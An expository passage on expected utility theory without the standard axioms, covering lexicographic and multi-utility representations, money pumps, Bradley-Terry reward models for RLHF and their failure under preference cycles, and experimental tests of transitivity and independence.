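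*A Study of Lexicographic Expected Utility* explains the order of priority by sorting the gaps between lotteries into classes. For the patient, the gap between death and partial recovery belongs to a higher class than the gap between partial and full recovery, because no chance of full recovery makes up for any added chance of death. With finitely many outcomes, there are finitely many classes. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* states the theorem with finite lists even for sequences of unlimited length, but such sequences can require an infinite list. For example, a collector may care infinitely more about her first coin than her second, infinitely more about her second than her third, and so on.

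The lists are less unique than vNM utilities. One can change the zero and unit of each number separately, and add any multiple of a higher-priority number to a lower-priority one, without changing the preferences the lists represent. For example, death could be (−1, −50) instead of (−1, 0), because the patient compares the second averages only when the first averages are equal.

In *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman give a condition under which two numbers are necessary and sufficient to represent preferences. Their Safety First axiom requires that a lottery with any positive chance of one disastrous outcome be worse than every lottery with no chance of it. They also assume that preferences among safe lotteries satisfy all four vNM axioms, and that not all safe outcomes are equally good.

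The probability of disaster then comes first. For example, one plan might have a 10% chance of disaster and another a 19% chance. Out of 100 equally likely tickets, ten lead to disaster under both plans, and by independence we can ignore them. On the other 90, the first plan is safe and the second leads to disaster on nine, so the first is better. If both plans have the same chance of disaster, the same cancellation leaves two safe lotteries, which an ordinary utility function ranks. *Elementary non-Archimedean utility theory* derives a similar result directly from the vNM theorem.

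If preferences over histories are also memoryless, each transition has an ordinary reward, which counts only if the rest of the history is safe. Suppose a mining robot can take one of two tunnels, and each unstable stretch has a 10% chance of a fatal collapse.

| Route | Unstable stretches | Loads of ore if safe | Two-number utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| North | 1 | 2 | (−0.10, 1.8) |
| South | 2 | 10 | (−0.19, 8.1) |

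The robot should go north, despite the ore in the south. But if it reaches a fork where both branches have one unstable stretch, the risks are equal and it should take the branch with more ore. It therefore has to track both the risk and the amount of ore when it plans.

### Would a large penalty do the same job?

A designer could instead give a fatal collapse a utility of −K. Going north then has an expected utility of 1.8 − 0.1K and going south 8.1 − 0.19K, so the robot goes north whenever K is above 70. In any known environment with finitely many plans, some finite penalty leads to the same plan as the two-number utility. Any penalty greater than the largest difference in expected reward divided by the smallest non-zero difference in risk is enough. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* accepts that a scalar reward may be enough when the environment is known and fixed.

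No single penalty works for every environment. Suppose K is a million, and in another mine the southern route raises the risk of a fatal collapse by one in a million but yields 6.3 more loads on average. The extra risk lowers the expected reward by 1 and the extra ore raises it by 6.3, so the robot goes south. A larger K only lowers the level of risk at which this happens. Even within one mine, a penalty that selects the best plan may rank other plans wrongly if the robot can randomise between plans, because randomising can make the difference in risk between two plans arbitrarily small.

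It is not obvious that the robot should go north in the second mine. A strict priority for safety would make it give up any amount of ore to reduce the risk of a collapse by one in a trillion. Exact ties in risk would also be as rare as exact ties in survival time, so the second number would hardly ever matter. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* concedes that objectives which cannot be traded off may be uncommon in practice, and cites an algorithm that allows some slack in each objective. But slack can make preferences cyclic. If the robot ignores differences in risk below one percentage point, and three plans have risks of 1%, 1.6% and 2.2% and increasing amounts of ore, it prefers the second to the first, the third to the second, and the first to the third.

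Lexicographic rewards are easier to plan with than constraints. The courier firm's limit on its average number of complaints violates independence as well as the Archimedean axiom, and under such constraints the best policy may have to randomise or depend on where the agent is likely to start. If lexicographic rewards are discounted at every priority level, some policy that never randomises is optimal from every starting state. This theorem doesn't cover the safety-first reward, whose first number is not discounted. But when the number of steps is fixed, working backwards from the last step still finds an optimal plan that never randomises, as it does for the power company.

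The main defence of the Archimedean axiom is that violating it can cost an agent money. *Money-Pump Arguments* considers someone who accepts no risk of sudden death for a second candy bar. She would pay a fixed sum to remove any chance of death, however small, so a seller could collect the money while giving up almost nothing. The book calls this only "almost" a money pump, since she does get a slightly lower risk of death. If she replies that death is infinitely worse than losing money, the book objects that she should then pay any finite amount for any reduction in risk, which seems fanatical, but someone who gives safety strict priority has already accepted that consequence.

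### Without completeness: a set of utilities that must agree

Von Neumann and Morgenstern found it "very dubious" that completeness is an appropriate idealisation (quoted in McCarthy, Mikkola and Thomas, 2021, *Expected utility theory on mixture spaces without the completeness axiom*). In 1962 Robert Aumann published the first systematic theory of expected utility without completeness. He considered most of the axioms unrealistic as descriptions of people, but found only completeness "hard to accept even from the normative viewpoint".

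Aumann showed that, for finitely many outcomes, independence and a weak continuity condition guarantee a utility function even without completeness. Its expectation is higher for A than for B whenever A ≻ B, and equal whenever A ~ B. But the function also assigns numbers to options the person cannot compare, so a higher number no longer implies a preference, and one cannot recover the person's preferences from the function alone.

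A set of utility functions can represent the preferences exactly, with A ≽ B when every function in the set gives A at least as high an expected utility as B. In 2004, Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok found the conditions for such a representation for lotteries over a compact space of prizes, such as all amounts from $0 to $100. Every lottery must be at least as good as itself, and preferences must be transitive, independent and closed. Closed means that if each lottery in one sequence is at least as good as the corresponding lottery in another, the same is true of their limits. McCarthy and colleagues note that Herstein and Milnor's weaker closed-set condition is enough when there are finitely many outcomes. They prove that it is not enough for the set of all lotteries over infinitely many prizes, which settles a question Dubra and his coauthors had left open.

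The utility functions in the set can belong to different people, as for the parent who considers A at least as good as B only when all her children do. *Expected multi-utility representations of preferences over lotteries* (2022) mentions such decision makers composed of several agents. The functions can also express one person's standards. The doctor who won't compare treatments with different risks of death needs three functions: the probability of death, minus the probability of death, and the probability of full recovery. The first two rank a pair of treatments the same way only if their risks of death are equal.

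Suppose the designer of an automated taxi cares about delay and hard braking. She thinks one hard stop is at least as bad as two minutes of delay and no worse than ten, but cannot narrow the range. Her set contains one utility function that treats a hard stop as equal to two minutes of delay and another that treats it as equal to ten.

| Plan | Delay (minutes) | Hard stops | Utility at 2 minutes per stop | Utility at 10 minutes per stop |
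|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0 | −10 | −10 |
| A⁺ | 9 | 0 | −9 | −9 |
| B | 4 | 1 | −6 | −14 |
| C | 12 | 1 | −14 | −22 |
| D | 9 | 1 | −11 | −19 |

She prefers A to D and D to C because both functions rank them that way, but she has no preference between A and B. Adding functions for the rates between 2 and 10 would not change her preferences, since each is a weighted average of the two she has.

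Her preferences also violate the Archimedean axiom. A mixture of A and C is exactly as good as D at a 3/4 chance of A under the first function and at a 1/4 chance under the second, so no mixture is exactly as good as D under both. Between these values she cannot compare the mixture with D. Theorems about incomplete preferences therefore use closed-set conditions, which do not require exact indifference.

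By the small-improvement argument, she is not indifferent between A and B. If she were, she would prefer A⁺ to B by transitivity, because A⁺ ≻ A and A ~ B. But A⁺ is still worse than B at 2 minutes per stop and better at 10, so she has no preference between A⁺ and B either. When two options are hard to compare, a small improvement to one need not make it preferred.

One reply is that she does have a ranking and is merely unsure what it is. Another is to give up transitivity rather than completeness, and treat her as indifferent between A and B and also between A⁺ and B. *Small amendment arguments* (van Hees, Jitendranath and Luttens, 2025) works out which rationality conditions such arguments need in order to show that preferences are incomplete. It suggests that answers like hers threaten the possibility of rational choice only if her preferences are complete.

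Defenders of completeness also argue that an agent can satisfy the axiom without forming an opinion on every pair in advance. *Money-Pump Arguments* treats a preference as a disposition to rank two options if one compares them. Similarly, a calculator can compute any sum without storing them all. This answers the objection that nobody has time for so many comparisons, but it doesn't help the taxi designer, who has made the comparison and still has no ranking.

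### Without transitivity: a score for each pair

Three relatives voting by majority can prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, and so can a large group of annotators whose judgements are pooled. Such preferences can still be represented numerically if each number is assigned to a pair of options rather than to a single option. Let s(A, B) be positive when A ≻ B, negative when B ≻ A and zero when neither is better. This score is skew-symmetric, meaning that s(A, B) = −s(B, A). An ordinary utility function u gives the special case s(A, B) = u(A) − u(B).

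In the early 1980s Peter Fishburn developed an expected utility theory of this kind for lotteries, with weaker conditions in place of transitivity and independence. The score of lottery p against lottery q is the average of s(x, y) when x is drawn from p and y independently from q. With a cycle there may be no best outcome, but if there are finitely many outcomes, von Neumann's minimax theorem guarantees that some lottery scores at least zero against every other. If the three scores in the cycle are equal, this lottery gives each outcome a probability of 1/3. Against A, for example, its losses from B cancel its gains from C.

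Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models*, use skew-symmetric scores to predict which of two responses from a language model people will prefer. The usual alternative, the Bradley–Terry model, gives each response one score and takes the log-odds of preferring A to B to be the difference between their scores. Their general preference model instead gives each response a vector. In two dimensions, the log-odds of preferring A = (a₁, a₂) to B = (b₁, b₂) are

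s(A, B) = a₁b₂ − a₂b₁.

If every vector has 1 as its second coordinate, this is a₁ − b₁, which is the Bradley–Terry model. Vectors arranged around a circle can represent a cycle. Place three unit vectors at 0, 120 and 240 degrees, so that A = (1, 0), B = (−0.5, 0.866) and C = (−0.5, −0.866), to three decimal places. Then

- s(A, B) = 1 × 0.866 − 0 × (−0.5) = 0.866
- s(B, C) = (−0.5) × (−0.866) − 0.866 × (−0.5) = 0.866
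- s(C, A) = (−0.5) × 0 − (−0.866) × 1 = 0.866

Log-odds of 0.866 correspond to a probability of about 0.70, so A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each about 70% of the time. The three log-odds add up to about 2.6, but under a Bradley–Terry model they would have to add up to zero, because each response's score appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign.

Two dimensions cannot represent every pattern. Suppose a fourth response D beats every member of the cycle A, B, C. In the plane, D beats exactly the vectors less than 180 degrees anticlockwise from it, so A, B and C must all lie in one half-plane. But vectors in a half-plane beat one another in order of angle, so they cannot form a cycle. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026) examines this case and extends the impossibility to any fixed number of dimensions, but only for embeddings that give each member of the cycle the same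 vector in every pair of coordinates. Without that restriction, four dimensions are enough. The first two coordinates can represent the cycle, with (0, 0) for D, and the last two can hold Bradley–Terry scores that put D above the rest.

Zhang and colleagues prove that one vector with 2k coordinates per response is enough to reproduce any skew-symmetric table of scores for k responses. Those vectors contain 2k² numbers in total, more than the table does, so the model saves space only when a few dimensions are enough. The model also saves computation, because it processes each response once rather than every pair.

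The general model correctly predicted every held-out comparison in tests on artificial cycles, such as one in which honest responses beat truthful ones, truthful ones beat helpful ones, and helpful ones beat honest ones. Bradley–Terry got 50% to 63% right. A gap was expected, because Bradley–Terry gives each response a single score, which can get at most two of the three comparisons in such a cycle right. On RewardBench, a benchmark of preference judgements, the general model raised accuracy from 74.9% to 82.3% with a small base model, but only from 90.6% to 91.9% with a larger one. These gains may not come from modelling cycles, because RewardBench compares one better response with one worse response for each prompt.

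They also used the two models to train language models. Those trained with the general model had a higher win rate against GPT-4 Turbo in all twelve comparisons, but they also wrote longer responses. After a correction for length, their win rate was lower in ten of the twelve.

### Money pumps and foresight

In the simple money pump against the cycle A ≻ B, B ≻ C, C ≻ A, the victim trades C for B, B for A, and then A plus a small fee for C. The pump works only if she doesn't look ahead. If she knows the trades in advance, she sees that accepting the second would lead her to accept the third and end up with C minus the fee. She prefers B to that, so she stops after the first trade and loses no money.

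In *A Simpler, More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight*, Gustafsson and Rabinowicz (2020) answer this defence with a money pump that works on someone who looks ahead. *Money-Pump Arguments* presents a version in which a trader asks for the fee first. The victim now starts with A, and the offers stop as soon as she accepts one. The fee is small enough that she still prefers A minus the fee to B.

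| Offer | If she accepts | If she refuses and then follows her preferences | Her choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | A minus the fee | B | Accept |
| Second | B | C | Accept |
| Third | C | A | Accept |

Working backwards, she sees that she would accept the third offer and therefore also the second, so she accepts the first. She pays for A, although she could have kept it for free by refusing all three offers. Earlier money pumps of this kind depended on her still trusting herself to choose rationally after an irrational choice. This one does not, because the offers end as soon as she chooses rationally.

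The main remaining reply is that she could decide at the start to refuse every offer and keep to that plan. *Money-Pump Arguments* objects that at the third offer she would have to keep A while preferring C. If making the plan changes her preferences so that she no longer prefers C to A, she avoids the loss because her preferences are no longer cyclic. The dispute is over whether a rational choice depends only on the options still available. If past plans can also give her a reason to act against her present preference, she can keep her cyclic preferences without losing money.

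The classic money pump argument applies only to cycles of strict preference, as Mongin (2012) points out in *The Extended Money Pump Argument*, so it also needs an extension to cover other failures of transitivity. Someone who cannot taste the difference between one and two lumps of sugar in her coffee, or between two and three, may be indifferent within each pair but prefer three lumps to one. To cover such cases, Gustafsson replaced the options with lotteries in 2010 and added a dominance principle.

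A similar money pump works against violations of independence. The patient who values certainty prefers certain partial recovery to an even chance of full or partial recovery. Suppose she is assured of partial recovery, and a coin toss will decide whether she is offered full recovery instead. She would accept that offer, so before the toss she faces the even chance she dislikes. She would therefore pay to prevent an offer that could only improve her health.

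### Why the argument is weaker for completeness

The taxi designer could also make herself worse off in two steps. She has no preference against replacing A⁺ with B, or against then replacing B with A, but after both changes she would have a plan with lower values than A⁺ on both of her utilities. Her preferences don't force her to make both changes, though. She can avoid the loss by never choosing a plan that is worse than one she has already turned down.

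*Money-Pump Arguments* therefore constructs a pump meant to force a loss. She starts with A, and the offers again end when she accepts one. She is offered, in order, A minus a small fee, A minus twice the fee, B, and B minus the fee. The fees are too small to settle any comparison with B. The argument relies on a rule of precaution: she should not refuse an option if doing so might leave her with something worse and cannot leave her with anything she prefers. Under this rule, she must take B at the third offer, because refusing might leave her with B minus the fee. She might accept or refuse the second offer. She must therefore accept the first offer and pay the fee, because refusing might leave her with A minus twice the fee.

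Without the rule of precaution, she can refuse all four offers and keep A. The book defends the rule with further principles, including that the rationality of a choice now cannot depend on what she will actually choose later. Its argument for completeness uses ten assumptions, compared with six for the argument against cycles.

Both women can keep A by sticking to a plan, but the one with cyclic preferences must turn down C at the last offer even though she prefers it. The taxi designer never has to act against a preference, because she has no preference between A and B, whether or not the fee is deducted from B. A plan can settle such choices for her without changing her incomplete preferences.

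## Noisy comparisons: when choice frequencies fit a scalar reward model

A preference relation records one answer for each pair of options, but people who face the same choice twice often choose differently, and different people disagree. Repeated comparisons give a probability for each pair, such as a 70% chance that A beats B. Developers of language models collect such data on a large scale for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which annotators see two responses to a prompt and pick the better one. Developers train a reward model to give each response a score that predicts these picks, then train the language model to produce high-scoring responses.

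Scores can match such data by giving the higher score to whichever option in a pair wins most of the comparisons. They can also reproduce how often that option wins, which is much harder.

### The Bradley–Terry model and Luce's axiom

Most reward models aim to reproduce the frequencies. To do this, they use the Bradley–Terry model, where r is an option's score:

log [P(A ≻ B) / P(B ≻ A)] = r(A) − r(B).

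When two responses have equal scores, each has a 50% probability of being chosen. A response that leads by 1 is chosen about 73% of the time, and one that leads by 2 about 88%. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (Dong, Yu and Poupart, 2026) derives the model from an annotator who adds a random error to her utility for each response and picks the one with the higher total. The errors must be independent and follow the Gumbel distribution, which has a bell-like curve. If the model instead allows any random mixture of rankings, even testing whether it fits the data can be computationally hard.

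Adding the same constant to every score leaves the differences unchanged, so the scores have no natural zero. Unlike vNM utilities, they have a fixed unit, because doubling every score would change the probabilities. Since annotators compare only responses to the same prompt, each prompt has its own arbitrary constant. A score of 3 on one prompt may therefore describe a worse response than a score of 1 on another. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) points out that relative scores make it hard to set a threshold for acceptable quality.

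Direct preference optimization uses the same freedom to train the language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (Raheja and Pochhi, 2026) explains that the reward implied by a language model's probabilities includes a sum over all possible responses. This sum depends only on the prompt, so it cancels in every comparison between responses to the same prompt.

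Luce's choice axiom of 1959 leads to the same model, starting from choices among any number of options. It requires the odds of choosing A rather than B to be the same whatever else is on offer. Suppose all choice probabilities are positive, and let v(x) be the probability of choosing x from the full set of options. The axiom implies that the odds of A against B in any smaller set are v(A) to v(B), so the probability of choosing A from a set is v(A) divided by the sum of v over that set. Setting r = log v gives the Bradley–Terry model for pairs.

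The axiom is implausible when some options are near-duplicates. Suppose a reader chooses equally often between a novel and a biography, and the shop then adds a second edition of the novel with a different cover. She would presumably still choose the biography about half the time, but if she likes the two covers equally, the axiom implies that she chooses it only a third of the time. Data on pairs cannot reveal such failures, because every choice has exactly two options. Alós-Ferrer and Mihm (2024) state in *A Characterization of the Luce Choice Rule* that the classical characterisation for pairs instead uses Luce's product rule, which compares the odds around a cycle.

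### The cycle condition

Suppose annotators have compared some pairs from a finite set of options, a chain of comparisons connects any two options, and each option in a compared pair is preferred with probability strictly between 0 and 1. Let ℓ(A, B) be the log-odds of preferring A to B, so that ℓ(B, A) = −ℓ(A, B). Bradley–Terry scores exist if and only if the log-odds sum to zero around every cycle of compared options. Xing (2026), in *Attention-Limited Reward Learning*, gives essentially the following proof.

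If scores exist, the sum around any cycle is zero, because each score is added once and subtracted once.

For the converse, suppose every cycle sums to zero. Pick any option O and set r(O) = 0. For every other option X, choose a chain of comparisons from X to O and let r(X) be the sum of the log-odds along it. Any other chain gives the same sum, because going to O along one chain and back along the other makes a closed loop. The loop splits into cycles, which sum to zero, and comparisons crossed once in each direction, which cancel. For any compared pair A and B, one chain from A to O goes first to B and then follows B's chain, so r(A) = ℓ(A, B) + r(B), as the model requires.

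The scores are unique up to an additive constant. If r and r′ both fit, then r − r′ has the same value at any two options that are compared directly. Chains of comparisons connect all the options, so r − r′ has the same value at every option.

For example, suppose A beats B with probability 0.7, and B beats C with probability 0.7. Each pair has odds of 7/3, so under Bradley–Terry the odds of A against C must be (7/3)² = 49/9, which is a probability of 49/58, or about 0.845. If A instead beats C with probability 0.6, the log-odds around the cycle sum to 0.847 + 0.847 − 0.405 = 1.289 rather than zero, and no Bradley–Terry scores exist. An ordinal utility function still exists, since giving A, B and C the values 2, 1 and 0 ranks the more frequent winner of every pair higher.

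A different curve would not help, because in any model where the probability rises with the difference in scores, A's lead over C is larger than its lead over B, so A must beat C at least 70% of the time. If A beat C 80% of the time, that would violate only the Bradley–Terry model and others with similar curves.

The condition is always met if the comparisons contain no cycles. For example, when annotators compare every new response only with one fixed baseline, Bradley–Terry scores always fit, so the data cannot be used to test the model.

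Probabilities of 0 and 1 need separate treatment because their log-odds are infinite. Echenique and Saito (2017), in *General Luce Model*, describe Alice, who never chooses soda over wine but sometimes chooses it over beer. In Luce's model, never choosing soda over wine gives soda a value of zero, so Alice could never choose it over anything. Their model lets some options dominate others, and the cycle condition, written as a product of odds, applies only where the probabilities are positive.

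### What the fit converges to when the condition fails

A fitting algorithm returns scores whether or not the cycle condition holds. The usual method, maximum likelihood, finds the scores that make the observed choices most probable. With these scores, each option's predicted number of wins equals its actual number of wins, since otherwise a small change in its score would improve the fit. The predictions for individual pairs can still be wrong, however much data there is.

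Xing shows that when all the probabilities are close to 50%, the fit approximates a weighted least-squares fit to the log-odds. Each pair's weight is its share of the comparisons. The scores therefore depend on which pairs the developer shows annotators, as well as on what the annotators prefer.

Xing attributes the condition's failure to limited attention. Each response has a reward that an annotator would give it after considering everything relevant. The log-odds for a pair equal the difference between the two rewards, multiplied by the attention the pair receives, plus a term for default tendencies such as liking familiar formats. If every pair receives the same attention and there are no default tendencies, Bradley–Terry scores are the rewards on another scale. When attention varies between pairs, a near-even split can mean that two responses are about equally good, or that one has a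 serious flaw few annotators notice.

In Xing's example, A, B and C have rewards of 2, 1 and 0. Annotators easily see that B is better than C, but A's advantages are hard to notice. The figures below use a moderate version of the example, with the same number of comparisons for each pair.

| Comparison | Actual probability | Fitted probability |
|---|---|---|
| A over B | 60% | 47% |
| A over C | 60% | 73% |
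| B over C | 88% | 75% |

The fitted scores are about 0.98 for A, 1.11 for B and 0 for C. B ranks first, although A is the best response and a majority prefers it to both B and C. More votes of the same kind would make the wrong ranking more certain. If annotators never compared A with C, the comparisons would not form a cycle, so scores of 2.4, 2 and 0 would fit exactly and rank A first.

Choice frequencies can satisfy the cycle condition even if the scores don't measure quality alone. If annotators consistently prefer concise answers, the scores can fit perfectly while measuring a mixture of quality and brevity. Xing proves that any set of rewards is compatible with the observed probabilities, given suitable default tendencies. Separating the rewards from these tendencies requires other information, such as how long annotators take to decide.

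### Pooling consistent annotators

Disagreement between attentive annotators can also violate the condition. Suppose three consistent annotators rank responses A, B and C in the cyclic pattern from the children's vote. In the pooled data, A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each with probability 2/3. The log-odds sum to 3 log 2, or about 2.08. If each pair is compared equally often, the Bradley–Terry fit gives all three responses the same score and predicts 50% for every pair.

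Pooling can break the condition even when annotators don't hold opposing views. Suppose half the annotators follow a Bradley–Terry model with scores of 4, 2 and 0 for A, B and C, and the other half toss a coin. In the pooled data, A beats B and B beats C with probability 0.69. A Bradley–Terry model would then require A to beat C with probability of about 0.83, but the pooled probability is 0.74. No single Bradley–Terry model fits the pooled data, even though each half fits one exactly and there is no majority cycle.

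In *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*, Liu, Long and colleagues (2025) require only that scores put the majority's choice first in each pair. If there are no ties, such scores exist exactly when there is no majority cycle. In a simulation over all the ways a population can divide among the six rankings of three responses, about 6% of the divisions produced a cycle.

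If at least three annotators rank responses at random, a majority cycle becomes almost certain as the number of responses grows. Liu and colleagues prove that its probability with n responses is at least 1 − c₁e^(−c₂n), for positive constants c₁ and c₂. With three annotators, any three responses form a cycle with probability 1/18, and separate groups of three are independent. We can split 300 responses into 100 such groups, so the probability of no cycle is at most (17/18)¹⁰⁰, or about 0.3%.

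Real annotators share many standards, so random rankings exaggerate their disagreement. Liu and colleagues extend the theorem to rankings that favour some responses over others, but only with weights kept within fixed bounds, so no response can be overwhelmingly better than the rest. The theorem also concerns only whether a cycle exists. One cycle among 300 responses rules out a perfect reward model, but a scalar reward could still order nearly all the pairs correctly.

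### The Borda count

If annotators compare every pair equally often, the Bradley–Terry fit ranks options by their Borda count, which is the average probability of beating another option. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, prove this for scores that can take any values. The fit matches each option's predicted total wins to its actual total. If r(A) > r(B), the model predicts that A beats every third option more often than B does, and that A beats B more than half the time. A therefore has more predicted wins than B, and so more actual wins. A small penalty on large scores keeps them finite when an option always wins, and leaves the ranking unchanged.

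*Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) gives an example with five people and three colours. Two people rank red first, then green, then blue. The other three rank blue first, then red, then green. Red wins 5 comparisons against green and 2 against blue, for a total of 7, while blue wins 6 and green 2. The fit puts red first, although a majority prefers blue to both other colours. Scores that agree with every majority exist because there is no majority cycle, but the fitting method does not produce them.

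Red is a defensible winner, since nobody ranks it last and two people rank blue last. But the result depends on green, which nobody ranks first. Without green, blue beats red by 3 to 2. The three who favour blue can exploit this by claiming to prefer green to red. The totals then become 6 for blue, 5 for green and 4 for red, so blue wins. Siththaranjan and colleagues likewise warn that annotators may have an incentive to misreport their preferences.

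According to *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (2024), the Borda count ranks A above B whenever everyone prefers A to B, but it does not always agree with majorities. Dong and colleagues cite work by Hollender and Kraiczy showing that suitably reweighting the Bradley–Terry loss can guarantee both properties.

The Borda count also does not reflect how much people care. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot for college applicants, most of whom have high incomes. Most users would rather not read about a grant for low-income students, so RLHF trains the chatbot to mention it less. This benefits the majority slightly at a large loss to the poorer students. Averaging everyone's utilities could favour mentioning the grant, but that average can't be computed from votes on pairs.

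### Finer representations expose more cycles

A reward model turns each response into a list of features, called an embedding, and computes a score from those features. Dong and colleagues show that the model's avoidable prediction loss is the sum of two parts. One part comes from different responses that have the same embedding. The other comes from preferences that no scalar can reproduce, even among responses with different embeddings.

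For example, suppose an embedding gives A and C the same features in the three-annotator cycle. Their scores must then be equal, so the model predicts 50% where the true probability is 2/3. B beats C with probability 2/3 and A with probability 1/3, so it appears evenly matched with the merged pair, and all the loss comes from the embedding. An embedding that separates the three responses removes this loss, but the cycle then causes the same total loss because the best-fitting scores are still equal.

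In experiments on synthetic data, joke ratings and sushi rankings, the first part of the loss fell as the embedding became more detailed, and the second part rose. The total was often lowest at an intermediate level of detail. Dong and colleagues take this as support for their theory that the most detailed embedding can be suboptimal. But if a finer embedding only adds distinctions, an unrestricted score function can ignore them, so the lowest achievable loss cannot rise. An increase in the total must have another cause, such as imperfect fitting or restrictions on the scores. The decomposition shows more convincingly that better features can reduce the loss only so far, because they cannot remove the loss due to cycles.

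### Is a scalar good enough?

The best evidence for scalar models comes from predicting the results of games. In *Is Elo Rating Reliable?*, Tang, Wang and Jin (2025) studied Elo ratings, which update one number per player after each game and in effect fit a Bradley–Terry model as results arrive. Their eight datasets covered seven games and sports, plus Chatbot Arena, where people vote between two language models' answers. Statistical tests rejected the Bradley–Terry model in all eight. Yet in seven, the best of three rating systems that gave each player a single strength score predicted results better than the more flexible systems, which could represent cycles.

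Tang and colleagues attribute this mainly to sparse data. A flexible model has more parameters to estimate, and most pairs of players never meet. In simulations that violated the Bradley–Terry model, the flexible systems did better once players had played enough games. The one real exception was Hearthstone, which had 27 players and thousands of games for each. Data for reward models are usually sparse too, since most responses appear in only a few comparisons.

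Reward models show a similar pattern. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* reports results for two models with 27 billion parameters, a Bradley–Terry model and one that reads both responses together. The second averaged slightly higher over four benchmarks, at 69.0 against 68.6. Without RewardBench, which has known data contamination, the Bradley–Terry model averaged higher, at 64.3 against 62.9.

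The measured loss from cycles is also small. Xing analysed 15,001 Chatbot Arena votes on 74 pairs of language models. The part of the log-odds that no scores could reproduce made up 4.2% of their total squared size, while sampling noise alone would produce 2.5% on average. The difference was statistically significant, though it weakened when ties counted as half a win for each side. The best scalar fit lost 0.0034 bits per comparison, of which Xing estimates only about 0.0013 was not noise. For the three-annotator cycle, the best scalar fit loses about 0.08 bits. The votes combine many people and prompts, so we cannot tell from them whether limited attention caused the cycles.

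However, a small average loss does not guarantee the right ranking. Suppose A beats B and C 52% of the time each, and B beats C 60% of the time. The Bradley–Terry fit again puts B above A, yet it loses only about 0.003 bits per comparison. This mistake hardly matters if 52% means that A and B are nearly equal, but it could matter a great deal if it means that few annotators noticed a serious flaw in B. We cannot tell from the votes which is true.

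The damage also depends on how strongly the language model optimises the scores. Training usually penalises moving away from the original model, with a weight β. In Raheja and Pochhi's formula for the optimal result, a score lead of d multiplies a response's odds by e^(d/β). In the example with the table, B's mistaken lead over A is about 0.12. With β = 1, this raises the odds of producing B rather than A by about 13%. With β = 0.01, it multiplies them by more than 100,000, so the language model almost never produces A, the better response.

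## Experiments on whether people and language models satisfy the axioms

Chatbot Arena pools votes from many people, so a cycle in the votes may not reflect any one person's preferences. A proper test of an axiom puts many questions to the same person or language model. Two or three answers can refute some axioms, but no number of answers can refute others.

### What a finite set of choices can refute

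Three choices that form a cycle violate transitivity. Two choices violate independence if someone prefers lottery p to lottery q but prefers a mixture of q and a third lottery r to a mixture of p and r in the same proportions.

No finite set of choices can refute topological continuity by itself. Suppose a man ranks twenty amounts of money in a strange but transitive order. If we plot a utility for each amount and join the points with straight lines, we get a continuous utility function that fits all his choices.

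Experiments can't test the Archimedean axiom, for a similar reason. The patient who always puts her risk of death first violates the axiom, but expected utilities with a large enough penalty for death reproduce any finite list of her choices. She can tell us that no chance of full recovery would justify any extra risk, but an experiment can't check that claim because it covers infinitely many choices.

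A test of completeness must let people decline to rank two options.

### Transitivity: cycles or noise?

The psychologist Amos Tversky published the most influential test of transitivity in 1969. He used five gambles in which a better chance of winning came with a smaller prize. *Transitivity of Preferences* (Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober, 2011) gives a version in 2007 dollars, which runs from a 7/24 chance of $28.00 to an 11/24 chance of $22.40, in steps of 1/24 and $1.40. Someone who ignores a difference of 1/24 will pick the larger prize when she compares neighbouring gambles. But the difference of 4/24 between the first and last gambles may be too large to ignore, and if she then picks the better chance, her choices form a cycle.

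Tversky screened 18 volunteers for signs of cyclic preferences and tested eight of them, showing each person every pair of gambles 20 times. People did not always make the same choice from a pair, so he counted a gamble as preferred if they chose it more than half the time. By this standard, some of the eight had cyclic preferences.

Regenwetter and his coauthors object that a majority cycle can come from someone whose preferences are transitive at every moment. In their example, a student offers his adviser a choice between two meeting places, and she always picks the one nearer to the classroom where she has just taught. Ranking the places by distance from each of her three classrooms gives the same cyclic pattern as the children's vote, so over many weeks she chooses A over B, B over C and C over A, each two thirds of the time.

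If each choice comes from some transitive ranking, the frequencies must satisfy a different condition. Whenever the ranking puts A above B and B above C, it also puts A above C, so

P(A over C) ≥ P(A over B) + P(B over C) − 1.

A second adviser chooses A over B and B over C 90% of the time each, but A over C only 70% of the time. His majority choices don't form a cycle, but no mixture of transitive rankings can produce these percentages, because any mixture that matched the first two would rank A over C at least 80% of the time.

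Regenwetter and colleagues applied this condition to Tversky's data. Six of the eight students violated it, but only one student's violation was too large to be plausibly explained by chance. Iverson and Falmagne had already shown in 1985 that only one of Tversky's majority cycles was statistically significant. Regenwetter's group then repeated the experiment with 18 unscreened students and three sets of gambles. One student violated the condition significantly, in two of the three sets.

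These results do not show that the other students had transitive preferences. Someone who always prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, but presses the wrong button a third of the time, would have the same choice frequencies as the first adviser and so pass the test. Asking about all three pairs on the same day would distinguish the two, because the person with cyclic preferences would give a cyclic set of answers on about a third of days and the adviser never would.

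The analysis by Regenwetter and his coauthors cannot use this information, because it treats each choice as a fresh draw from the mixture of rankings. Birnbaum's published comment, *Testing Mixture Models of Transitive Preference* (2011), contrasts this approach with another way of analysing such data. *Risky decision making* reports that several later studies, including some by Birnbaum, also failed to reproduce Tversky's pattern. However, in *Intransitivity and transitivity of preferences*, Ranyard and Taylor took six replications of Tversky's task and fitted a model in which people compare gambles one feature at a time. They found that many individuals predictably produced majority cycles. The evidence against transitivity is therefore much weaker than the fame of Tversky's study suggests, but these findings do not rule out mild cycles in some people.

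### Independence: the Allais choices

The French economist Maurice Allais devised the classic challenge to the independence axiom in 1953. Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky used a version with smaller prizes in 1979. The table shows their version as a draw from 100 equally likely tickets.

| Option | 33 tickets | 1 ticket | 66 tickets |
|---|---|---|---|
| First choice, safer | 2,400 | 2,400 | 2,400 |
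| First choice, riskier | 2,500 | 0 | 2,400 |
| Second choice, safer | 2,400 | 2,400 | 0 |
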